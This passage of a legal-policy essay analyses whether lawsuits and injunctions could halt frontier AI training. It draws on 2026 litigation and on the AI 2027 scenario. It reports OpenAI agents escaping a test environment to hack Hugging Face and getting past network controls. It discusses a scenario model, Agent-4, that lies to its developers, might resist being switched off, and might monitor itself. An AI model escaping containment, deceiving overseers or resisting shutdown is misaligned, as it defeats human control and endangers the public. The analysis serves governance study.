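| California, election deepfakes | Kohls | 17 September 2024 | Granted, 2 October 2024 | 15 |
| California, training data | xAI | 29 December 2025 | Refused, 4 March 2026 | 65 |
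| Colorado, discrimination | xAI | 9 April 2026 | None | – |
| Minnesota, sexual images | xAI | 27–29 July 2026 | Refused, 4 September 2026 | 37–39 |

xAI asked for two injunctions in 2026 and got neither. In August of that year, another federal judge in California refused requests by Meta and TikTok for injunctions against Bonta (the *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026)). Plaintiffs have meanwhile won orders against AI companies. iyO got its TRO over OpenAI's brand name faster than Kohls got his injunction, and the *New York Times* case produced the order to preserve ChatGPT conversations.

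Neither order limited what OpenAI could train, and the four nonprofits that want to freeze frontier development did not sue until November 2026. The cases therefore support only the claim that judges will block a law that restricts or compels speech more readily than they will halt a training run. A law that only required labs to switch off a model showing signs of sabotage would regulate conduct, and a judge might apply only rational-basis review. OpenBrain would then lose the easier way to show irreparable harm that a speech claim provides. It would probably argue, as xAI did in Colorado, that changing or restricting a model interferes with speech.

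### Whether judges should treat them differently

The Constitution gives courts a reason to treat a request to block an AI law differently from a request to halt a training run. Most of its guarantees restrict governments, not private companies. A state can fine people for what they say, so judges have a duty to quickly block a law that unconstitutionally restricts speech. By contrast, a judge who halts a training run without a clear statute imposes a rule that no legislature has passed. Legislators can also rewrite a law after a court blocks it, as California could do by exempting satire from its deepfake law.

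This argument is strongest for censorship and weaker for safety reports. An injunction against a law overrules elected legislators, and nobody seriously claims that a lab has a right to release a model that kills people. The argument also assumes there is time to correct a mistake. If a judge wrongly suspended a reporting law in October of the *AI 2027* scenario, an appeals court might not restore it until the following summer, after humans had lost control. Judges could reduce that risk by blocking only the part of a law that requires labs to publish information and letting the state receive the same information in confidence. In *NetChoice*, however, the Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction against reports meant for the attorney general rather than the public.

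A court could also block a voluntary slowdown by AI labs, although the constitutional defence does not apply there. In September 2026 an antitrust lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Federal antitrust law expressly lets private plaintiffs, such as subscribers who think AI is improving too slowly, seek an injunction against a threatened loss. Someone who fears that AI is improving too fast has no comparable statute and has to adapt a claim from another area of law.

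## When the federal government is a party, and when orders are not obeyed

A plaintiff who wants to halt a training run has a harder case if the White House wants the run to continue. The Justice Department would probably join any serious lawsuit on the lab's side. It could submit evidence the plaintiff is not allowed to see and raise defences that a private company lacks.

### Secrets in court

The government's strongest defence is the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set the rules in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three widows had sued over the crash of an Air Force bomber and asked for the accident report. The justices let the Air Force withhold the report without reading it themselves. The report became public about half a century later. It described poor maintenance, and the families said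 it had never contained a military secret.

The privilege can also end a case against a private company. Five men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, for allegedly arranging the flights that took them to secret CIA detention. The government joined the case and claimed the privilege. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the suit 6–5, because even Jeppesen's defence might have exposed secrets. Former employees suing OpenBrain could lose the same way before any judge considered whether Agent-4 was dangerous.

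The *New York Times* article about the memo might not help them. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court let the government stop two former CIA contractors from confirming that a secret prison had existed in Poland, although journalists had reported on it for years. OpenBrain's staff could likewise have to stay silent about a memo that millions of people had read about. The former employees would do better with evidence that was never classified, such as the outside evaluator's July test of Agent-3-mini.

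Federal judges can read classified papers without a security clearance, but the plaintiff's lawyers need one, and the executive branch decides who gets it. A judge could read the government's evidence in private, but then nobody on the plaintiff's side could point out mistakes in it.

A state attorney general might not be able to keep the case in state court either. A company that acts under a federal officer's direction can move a lawsuit to federal court by filing a notice, and the state judge must then stop proceedings unless a federal judge sends the case back. Tyson Foods tried this when families sued over workers who died of COVID-19, arguing that the government had wanted its meat plants open. An appeals court rejected that argument in 2021. OpenBrain would have a stronger argument, since it has a federal contract and officials help to run it.

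### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders. It also lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the president uses this law against OpenBrain's rivals.

Section 707 of the act also protects anyone who complies with an order under the act from liability for resulting "damages or penalties", even if a court later finds the order invalid. If the White House ordered OpenBrain to keep Agent-4 running, the company could use this section as a defense against lawsuits from people Agent-4 later harmed. That would weaken one of the few financial reasons a lab has to be careful.

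The protection has limits. Chemical companies that made Agent Orange for the military, some of them under compulsory orders, still paid $180 million to settle veterans' claims. In 1996 the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse two of them. Section 707 also doesn't mention injunctions. A plaintiff could still ask a judge to stop the training run, but the judge would first have to decide whether the president's order was lawful.

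### The steel mills

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the rival labs' leaders accept the president's plan without suing. *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) suggests what might happen if they refused.

On 8 April 1952, hours before a nationwide steel strike, President Harry Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. American troops were fighting in Korea, and Truman said the troops needed the steel. The companies went to court, but a judge refused them a temporary restraining order on 9 April. Another judge, David Pine, granted an injunction on 30 April, and an appeals court suspended it the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May without waiting for the appeal, heard argument on 12 and 13 May, and ruled 6–3 for the companies on 2 June. Truman gave the mills back immediately, and the workers went on strike.

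The steel companies won in 55 days, but the government held the mills throughout. If the president in *AI 2027* seized the data centres of OpenBrain's rivals on 1 November and the courts moved as fast as they did in 1952, the final ruling would come on 26 December. By then, OpenBrain could complete two of its three-week training runs on the seized chips. The government can return steel mills much as they were, but no judge could take away what OpenBrain had learned from those runs.

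An interim order might limit the damage. While the steel case was pending, the Supreme Court left the mills in government hands but barred Sawyer from changing pay or working conditions unless the companies and the union agreed. A judge could similarly let the government hold the data centres but forbid OpenBrain from using them.

The rivals would have a strong legal case. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to seize property, and that Truman had neither. The Defense Production Act let the president take property at the time, but Truman hadn't followed its procedure, which his lawyers called "much too cumbersome". Congress let that power expire in 1953. The president in *AI 2027* would have to argue that closing five companies' projects and selling their computing power is a way to "allocate" facilities. An order to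 rent some chips to OpenBrain might count as allocation, but a forced sale looks much more like Truman's seizure.

The scenario's assumption that a president would want the leaders' consent is therefore reasonable. But a president who needed the chips for only two months could take them without consent and accept losing in court later.

### Anthropic's two lawsuits

In 2026 Anthropic sued the federal government after refusing a demand from the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 and wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

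The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it.

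The government never used the Defense Production Act, so no judge had to decide whether a president can use it to remove a model's safeguards. Instead, Hegseth made formal designations under two procurement laws on 3 March. Congress requires challenges under one of them, section 4713, to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Step | Days since filing |
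|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Both | Anthropic sues | 0 |
| 26 March | San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin grants a preliminary injunction | 17 |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Three judges refuse to suspend the section 4713 designation | 30 |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims | 171 |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | The judges uphold the section 4713 designation, 2–1 | 200 |
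| 13 October | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case | 218 |
| 18 November | D.C. Circuit | The government opposes a rehearing | 254 |

Agencies had obeyed the president faster than any court could act. On 27 February, within hours of his post, the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, and the federal purchasing agency suspended Anthropic's models. The Pentagon later argued that the two men's posts had no legal force and so caused no irreparable harm, according to Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* (2026). Lin's injunction came 27 days after the posts.

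The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the agencies and Hegseth from carrying out the ban, but it did not bind Trump. Judge Lin suspended the order for seven days, set a bond of $100 and required a report on compliance by 6 April. She left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from other suppliers. The government appealed on 2 April without asking for an emergency stay.

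In August, Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had misused the other procurement law, section 3252. His department's whole explanation was a four-page memo, and two days later its author told Anthropic that "we are very close here" on a new contract. Lin also asked why the government would have considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security if it really feared sabotage. But she rejected Anthropic's argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

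In April, the D.C. Circuit judges did not say who was likely to win. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they thought it was mostly financial and noted signs that the dispute had been good for Anthropic's business. They gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its AI suppliers during "an active military conflict". They agreed to expedite the case, but it took until September.

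The September ruling depended on the wording of the two laws. Section 3252 covers sabotage by "an adversary", while section 4713 covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers, as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports.

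Anthropic has therefore defeated the government-wide ban but not the Pentagon's own. Lin's injunction is now permanent, while the section 4713 designation remains in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, saying the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied that the case raises no question important enough for the full court (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

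The case is encouraging for a lab that defies the White House over safety. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and Judge Lin blocked most of the punishment within weeks. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the military's need for a reliable supplier. The D.C. Circuit's later decision largely meets that objection, because the Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic from its own work.

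That decision could discourage labs from training AI systems to follow the law, one of the safeguards proposed in *AI 2027*. Under Katsas's reading of section 4713, the Pentagon might exclude a lab because its model would refuse orders the model classified as illegal.

The case is less useful for judging whether a plaintiff could stop a lab that the White House supports. Lin was protecting a company from punishment for its speech, and she did not order the military to use or stop using anything. Former employees seeking to halt OpenBrain would be asking for something closer to what the D.C. Circuit refused in April. Their injury would be far more serious than lost contracts, but the government would argue that the country needed Agent-4 for its defence.

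### When officials do not comply

If a private company disobeys a court order, a judge can impose fines that grow quickly. In 2023 a judge fined Twitter for missing a deadline to give prosecutors data from Donald Trump's account. The fine started at $50,000 a day and doubled daily. Twitter complied three days late and owed $350,000, and an appeals court upheld the fine. At the same rate, the total would pass $52 billion after 20 days. A lab could treat California's $1 million penalty for breaking a safety framework as a business cost, but it could not do the same with a fine that large.

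Fines work less well against the government, which can claim immunity from many of them and would pay any others with public money. In a 2018 study, the Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo found that judges were willing to hold federal agencies in contempt, but that higher courts almost always blocked the penalties. He thought agencies usually obeyed anyway because officials considered a contempt finding shameful, but this depends on officials caring what judges think of them.

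On 15 March 2025, Judge James Boasberg told government lawyers that planes taking Venezuelan migrants out of the country must turn round, but the planes flew on to El Salvador. The government argued that only his written order counted and that it did not cover people who had already left American airspace. Boasberg found probable cause for criminal contempt in April. In August, two of three appeals judges, Katsas and Neomi Rao, threw out that finding. The same two judges later formed the majority against Anthropic. In December, judges were still arguing over whether Boasberg could investigate further.

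Other reported violations are more routine:

- The *Washington Post* examined 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against the administration by July 2025. Plaintiffs or judges had accused it of defying or frustrating the courts in 57 of them, or about a third. The White House denied defying any orders.
- In January 2026, Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, listed 96 orders that the immigration agency ICE had violated in 74 cases. The Department of Homeland Security called him an activist judge, although he is a conservative whom George W. Bush appointed.
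- In February 2026, the Justice Department admitted violating more than 50 orders in a review of 547 immigration cases in New Jersey. It apologised and said the violations were unintentional.

These numbers don't show how often the government disobeys courts in general. The *Post* counted accusations as well as findings, and the other two counts come from a sudden wave of immigration cases. Many of the violations were missed deadlines, and officials often complied eventually. But in *AI 2027*, complying late could be enough to make an order useless, because Agent-5 may replace Agent-4 within days of the leak.

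The threat of contempt can still make officials act. Schiltz ordered the acting head of ICE to appear in person and explain why a detainee had not received a hearing. ICE released the man, and the judge cancelled the appearance. An official ordered to explain in court why OpenBrain's data centre was still running might also switch it off to avoid appearing.

If an official refused outright to obey an order and the Marshals would not enforce it, the judge could appoint someone else to do so. The judge could also appoint a private lawyer to prosecute criminal contempt if the Justice Department wouldn't. Neither appointee could do much against armed federal officers guarding a data centre. A state judge could call on the local sheriff, who doesn't answer to the president, but OpenBrain could try to move a state case to federal court before the sheriff was needed.

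### When the staff cannot carry out an order

The law does not treat an AI system as a person, so a court cannot hold it in contempt, fine it or jail it. A judge can punish only the people who run it, and they have a defence to civil contempt if they produce evidence that they could not obey the order. If OpenBrain's engineers had honestly tried to shut down Agent-4 and failed, a judge would have no reason to keep fining them.

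A model's developer may not be able to shut it down. Neither side in the San Francisco case disputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after the Pentagon has deployed it. An order to stop Claude from running on a classified system would therefore have to name the department or the contractor that operates the system, because Anthropic could not carry it out.

A judge can sometimes require help from outsiders under the All Writs Act, a law from 1789. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld an order that made a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers that suspects dialled. A judge could use the same power to make an electricity company cut off a data centre. Outsiders can fight such orders, as Apple did after a judge ordered it in February 2016 to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The government dropped its request 41 days after the order because it had found another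 way in.

Cutting the power would also let the judge check compliance. By late 2027, an engineer's sworn statement that Agent-5 was off might rely on a screen that Agent-5 controlled. An inspector could instead read the meter at the substation, using equipment with no connection to OpenBrain's network. The reading would show whether that data centre had stopped, but not whether a copy of the model was running somewhere else.

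## Two timing tests: the incidents of summer 2026 and AI 2027's October

When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company did not know about it for days. The dates of the response are real-world evidence of how soon companies, legislators, agencies and courts act after a lab loses control of its AI. They also help estimate what a lawsuit could do in *AI 2027* if a plaintiff filed it on the day the memo leaked.

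### The response to the Hugging Face hack

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The table counts days from Hugging Face's disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI identifies its agents and moves to contain them | 4 |
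| August, before the 24th | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI | 16–38 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | 33 |
| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena | 39 |
| September | California opens an investigation | 47–76 |
| 5–11 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry | 51–57 |
| 25 September | OpenAI says it has paused training its most capable models | 71 |
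| 28 September | Florida asks a judge to restrict OpenAI's development of new models | 74 |
| 29 September | LASST sues OpenAI | 75 |
| 30 September | News breaks of a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation | 76 |
| 1 October | California announces a subpoena | 77 |
| October | Eight states sue OpenAI | 77–107 |
| 12 November | Four nonprofits sue five AI developers | 119 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 123 |

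By mid-November, no court had restricted OpenAI's work because of the hack.

The states acted before Congress did. The attorneys general of 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who reported problems and stop the tests that had led to the hack until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. No judge had ordered OpenAI to stop the tests, so it could ignore that demand without being in contempt. Alabama then issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

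Axios reported the Senate inquiry in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The timing of the FTC's industry-wide investigation is less certain. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, describes it as following the hack, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the hack. Myrow warns that such investigations can take years.

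OpenAI paused training twice before anyone asked a judge to order it. In August it paused training for models close to deployment, Axios reported. In September it stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got past the network controls around its training environment and reached a public chatbot. The September pause came three days before Florida went to court, so Florida's request cannot have caused it. The attorneys general's letter was also from August, but nothing on record shows that the letter led to that month's pause or the pause to the letter.

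Most of the delay came before any judge had a request to consider, since nobody asked for an order limiting OpenAI's development until day 74. Some plaintiffs gained evidence by waiting. By 25 September, Florida could cite several dozen intrusions or attempts, including some aimed at the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026). LASST could allege that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and then supervised the agents poorly, as Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports. That allegation may help LASST show that OpenAI acted "knowingly".

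The crisis in *AI 2027* lasts 61 to 91 days after the leak. In the first 61 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, officials sent a letter and a subpoena and opened a Senate inquiry. By day 91, Florida and LASST had each requested a court order. On *AI 2027*'s timeline, California's own lawsuit would have come too late.

But the hack was a much smaller emergency than Agent-4. OpenAI had contained the agents within days, and its later pauses gave officials less reason to rush. Lawyers would also be better prepared for a second incident, because several cases against OpenAI are already open and the plaintiffs can file emergency motions in them without starting new lawsuits.

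### Florida's request to stop new models

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, before the hack, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back, Dickerson (2026) reported on 14 September in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. Two weeks later, Uthmeier asked a state judge in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, Florida's term for a preliminary injunction.

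Florida's attorney general wants the judge to stop OpenAI from developing any new model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. His other requests concern children's use of ChatGPT and claims about its safety. He wrote of OpenAI's leaders that "they have asked the government to tie them to the mast," according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

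OpenAI's leaders had made many statements he could quote. Altman had told the UN Security Council that the company "should not train models" unless it could make "an extremely strong case" that people could control them. Paul Christiano, a new member of its board, had written of "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A plaintiff can usually use a company's own statements against it, whereas Musk's side struggled because the newspaper articles it offered were hearsay.

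Uthmeier also argues for an easier legal test than *Winter*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, he says that Florida's consumer protection law requires only a "clear legal right" to the order, and that he can establish this right by showing he will probably win. If the judge agrees, Florida would not have to prove that a catastrophe is likely.

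The request has two weaknesses. First, a ban on developing models goes well beyond a complaint about what ChatGPT told its users, and a mismatch between claim and remedy hurt the plaintiffs in *Winter*. Second, the Florida law provides for injunctions that are "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts that such an order could control development outside the state. A court with power over a company can often control what it does elsewhere, but that wording gives OpenAI a good argument that the order would stop at Florida's borders.

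The September pause probably made the request less urgent, but the request still has a purpose. OpenAI says it will resume training when it is confident in its additional safeguards, while Florida wants someone outside the company to make that decision.

The motion was still pending on 12 November, according to Hindustan Times, 45 days after Uthmeier filed it. The same county's court can refuse a request much faster. On the night of 16 October, Florida's Republican Party asked it to ban advertisements about a grand jury report without first hearing the other side. WLRN's *Appeals court denied Hope Florida publication ban, opens second leak probe* (2026) reports that the first judge withdrew and her replacement denied the emergency request on 20 October, telling the party to arrange a hearing.

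Florida's suit also shows that a lab cannot assume a state will follow the president's policy just because the same party runs the state and the White House. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* describes Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, as at odds with the Trump administration over AI.

The eight states that sued in October allege that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others. Hindustan Times reports that they also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values. Like Florida, they will have difficulty connecting that remedy to the injury they allege.

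### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack itself in San Francisco Superior Court, 46 days after announcing his subpoena. He alleges that OpenAI tested a dangerous product without enough safeguards or monitoring and misled the public about its safety, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

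OpenAI replied that every major lab has this problem and that none of its other incidents was as severe. Bonta's office points to an agent that broke into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. If a lab's agents had already broken into one outside system, the lab would have a harder time arguing that the next break-in was unforeseeable.

The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI obstructed the investigation. The company says it briefed Bonta's office several times. His 2025 agreement with OpenAI gave him regular meetings and a right to timely information, yet he decided he needed a subpoena. An attorney general dealing with OpenBrain should probably not rely on meetings alone.

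Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could lead a judge to order better monitoring of agents and other safeguards, or could produce a fuller account of the hack through discovery. An order to improve monitoring would fit Bonta's claim much better than a ban on new models. But in a crisis like the one in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain could comply by having Agent-4 monitor itself, unless the judge required an independent monitor.

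### A lawsuit on the day of the leak

Suppose the *New York Times* publishes OpenBrain's memo on Monday 4 October 2027, 88 days before the end of the year. California's attorney general sues the same day. One of the alignment researchers contacted the office in September, as SB 53 allows, so the lawyers already have a complaint and a sworn statement.

The attorney general files in San Francisco Superior Court under the Unfair Competition Law. The complaint alleges that OpenBrain broke its published safety framework and misled the public about its control of Agent-4. The state asks for two things until the court can hold a full hearing:

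- OpenBrain must keep every saved version of Agent-4, along with its logs, and let independent experts question those versions.
- OpenBrain must stop using Agent-4 to conduct or direct research on its successor.

The second request resembles one in the nonprofits' real lawsuit. They want to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

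California law would make it somewhat easier for the state to get an injunction. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that when a government seeks an injunction under a law that expressly provides for one, and shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm. The state is also exempt from posting a bond.

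The following timetable is fast but not impossible, because each legal step takes about as long as a similar step in a real case.

| Day | Date | Step | Real case used for the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 October | The attorney general sues and requests a TRO | None |
| 2 | 6 October | The judge hears both sides and grants both requests | *Progressive*: 1 day |
| 3 | 7 October | OpenBrain moves the case to federal court | None |
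| 15 | 19 October | The Justice Department supports OpenBrain | Colorado: 15 days |
| 17 | 21 October | The TRO expires; a federal judge grants a preliminary injunction but suspends it for a week | Anthropic: 17 days |
| 23 | 27 October | An appeals court suspends the injunction | Perplexity: the day before the order took effect |
| 28–57 | November | OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally | – |
| 88 | 31 December | Humans probably lose their last chance of control | – |
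| 164 | 16 March 2028 | The appeals court rules | Perplexity: 141 days after the first stay |

The attorney general wins twice in this version, but the orders restrain OpenBrain for only 15 days. Even if the federal judge made the injunction effective immediately, the appeals court could suspend it within hours, as happened in the steel case.

Moving the case to federal court would help OpenBrain because the state TRO would normally last no more than another 14 days, and the federal judge would probably apply *Winter* instead of California's presumption. The attorney general could ask the judge to send the case back, as Florida did successfully. But OpenBrain would argue that it was acting under federal officers, and federal law lets a company appeal when a judge rejects that argument.

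The appeals court might suspend only the ban on research, since keeping old models would cost OpenBrain little.

### Legal delays measured in AI progress

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' AI 2027 scenario, Agent-4's copies make about a year of algorithmic progress every week in September 2027. At that rate, about a year of progress happens during each week of legal delay.

| Legal delay | Days | Years of progress |
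|---|---|---|
| A judge suspends an injunction to allow an appeal | 7 | 1.0 |
| A TRO without notice runs its normal course | 14 | 2.0 |
| Florida's motion against OpenAI, up to 12 November 2026 | 45 | 6.4 |
| Musk waits for a ruling on his injunction | 95 | 13.6 |
| California sues OpenAI after Hugging Face's disclosure | 123 | 17.6 |

A TRO that actually stopped the research would prevent two years of progress. During a wait as long as Musk's, OpenBrain would make more than 13 years of progress. Evidence would go out of date just as quickly. If an expert tested Agent-4 on the day of the leak, the results would be more than two years of progress out of date by the time the federal judge ruled on 21 October.

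These 13 years refer only to progress in algorithms, not to change in the world as a whole. OpenBrain would still need chips and electricity, which can't improve as quickly. The rate would also change over time, and would probably rise once Agent-5 took over the research.

### The chance that the order works

For the lawsuit to work, a court order must stop OpenBrain from using Agent-4 on its successor by the end of October and remain effective until the end of December. That requires five things. A plaintiff able to sue must come forward in time and have evidence that a court can use. A judge must grant the order, no higher court may suspend it, and OpenBrain must obey. The overall chance is the product of five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

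P(success) = P(plaintiff) × P(evidence) × P(order) × P(no stay) × P(obedience)

Both sets of numbers below are illustrative guesses, because there are no similar cases to count. The last two columns show how the result changes when one step takes its value from the other set and the other four stay the same.

| Step | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Pessimistic result if this step improves | Optimistic result if this step worsens |
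|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able plaintiff | 30% | 90% | 0.27% | 4.6% |
| Usable evidence | 40% | 80% | 0.18% | 6.9% |
| Order granted | 5% | 40% | 0.72% | 1.7% |
| No stay | 30% | 60% | 0.18% | 6.9% |
| Obedience | 50% | 80% | 0.14% | 8.6% |
| **All five** | **0.09%** | **14%** | – | – |

The result ranges from about one in 1,100 with pessimistic guesses to about one in seven with optimistic ones. The guess about whether a judge grants the order affects the result most because it has the widest range.

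The optimistic figure for a plaintiff is fairly believable because in 2026 more than a dozen attorneys general acted against OpenAI within months. The pessimistic figure allows for them again taking too long, or for Congress having removed their power to act by then.

The court might not get the evidence if the researcher backed out or the government claimed the state secrets privilege. The range for the order is wide because no American judge was known to have halted the training of a frontier model by mid-November 2026, though no attorney general had come to court with a memo like OpenBrain's either.

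Perplexity got a stay, but Judge Lin's order in Anthropic's favor took effect without the government asking for an emergency stay. In AI 2027, obedience to a court order would depend on OpenBrain's executives and engineers, the officials on its committee, and whether Agent-4 would let anyone turn it off.

A single set of numbers also doesn't show how much depends on the White House. Every step after the first would be harder if the president supported OpenBrain, and every step would be easier if he turned against it. In the second case, though, he could probably stop Agent-4 without a court. The lawsuit would matter most if the administration were divided, as it is in the story in October.

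The state's first request has better odds. Suppose the chance that a judge orders OpenBrain to keep the old models and let experts question them is 30 per cent in the pessimistic set and 80 per cent in the optimistic one, and the chance of avoiding a stay is 70 and 90 per cent respectively. With the other figures unchanged, the overall chances are 1.3 per cent and 41 per cent. In the slowdown ending, researchers question old versions of Agent-4 and discover that it has been lying, so this smaller order might be more useful than its modest demands suggest.

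### A crisis that lasts three years

Now suppose the memo leaks three years before humans lose control, and AI progress is a tenth as fast as in the story. A 95-day wait would then use about 9 per cent of the available time, and AI would make about 1.4 years of progress during it. Musk's case took 651 days from the federal complaint to the verdict, so even a full trial could finish in time.

The same calculation, again with invented figures, gives a more encouraging result:

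| Step | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Able plaintiff | 60% | 95% |
| Usable evidence | 60% | 90% |
| Order granted | 10% | 60% |
| No lasting stay | 50% | 80% |
| Obedience | 60% | 90% |
| **All five** | **1.1%** | **37%** |

The judge's decision is still the most important step. Extra time helps the plaintiff collect evidence and survive a temporary stay, but it does not create a legal duty to stop training. Legislators could create that duty within three years, perhaps by reviving the parts of SB 1047 that paired an injunction with a ban on dangerous models. The labs could use the same three years to persuade Congress to override such laws.

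### Effects without a lasting injunction

The 15-day restraint in the October lawsuit could still matter if the committee voted during it. OpenBrain's researchers would have two weeks to question old versions of Agent-4 without new work accumulating. Committee members who wanted to slow down would need to persuade only two colleagues, and could tell them that a judge had already required it.

The lawsuit would also make more than the memo public. If the researcher swore to the facts in an unsealed statement, journalists could quote it and OpenBrain would have to answer under oath. Other employees might then come forward, or at least refuse to sign declarations they believed were false. A safety researcher who had lost an internal argument in September could raise it again in October, when the company's lawyers would be worried about the same question.

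But suing would also warn OpenBrain, which would know roughly when the judge was likely to rule and could hurry to finish Agent-5 before then. Its leaders might even persuade the committee to vote early, so they could tell the court that the government had already approved Agent-4.

An effective order could also help a competitor. OpenBrain's Chinese rival is two months behind, so a 15-day halt would cut OpenBrain's lead by about a quarter. An 86-day halt, from 6 October to the end of December, would put the rival ahead. A California judge could not stop work at a laboratory in China, and an order against OpenBrain alone would not bind its American competitors either. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri made a similar point about Florida's motion, calling for policies that apply to "the entire AI industry – not just one company", Hindustan Times reported.

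The nonprofits partly answer that objection by suing five developers together. Losing the race would also matter less if nobody controlled Agent-4, because OpenBrain could not use a model that was working for itself to protect the United States. The committee would still have to consider that the rival's model might be just as dangerous and its developers less willing to stop. This is another reason for a judge to start with the saved versions of Agent-4, which experts could question while OpenBrain kept most of its lead.
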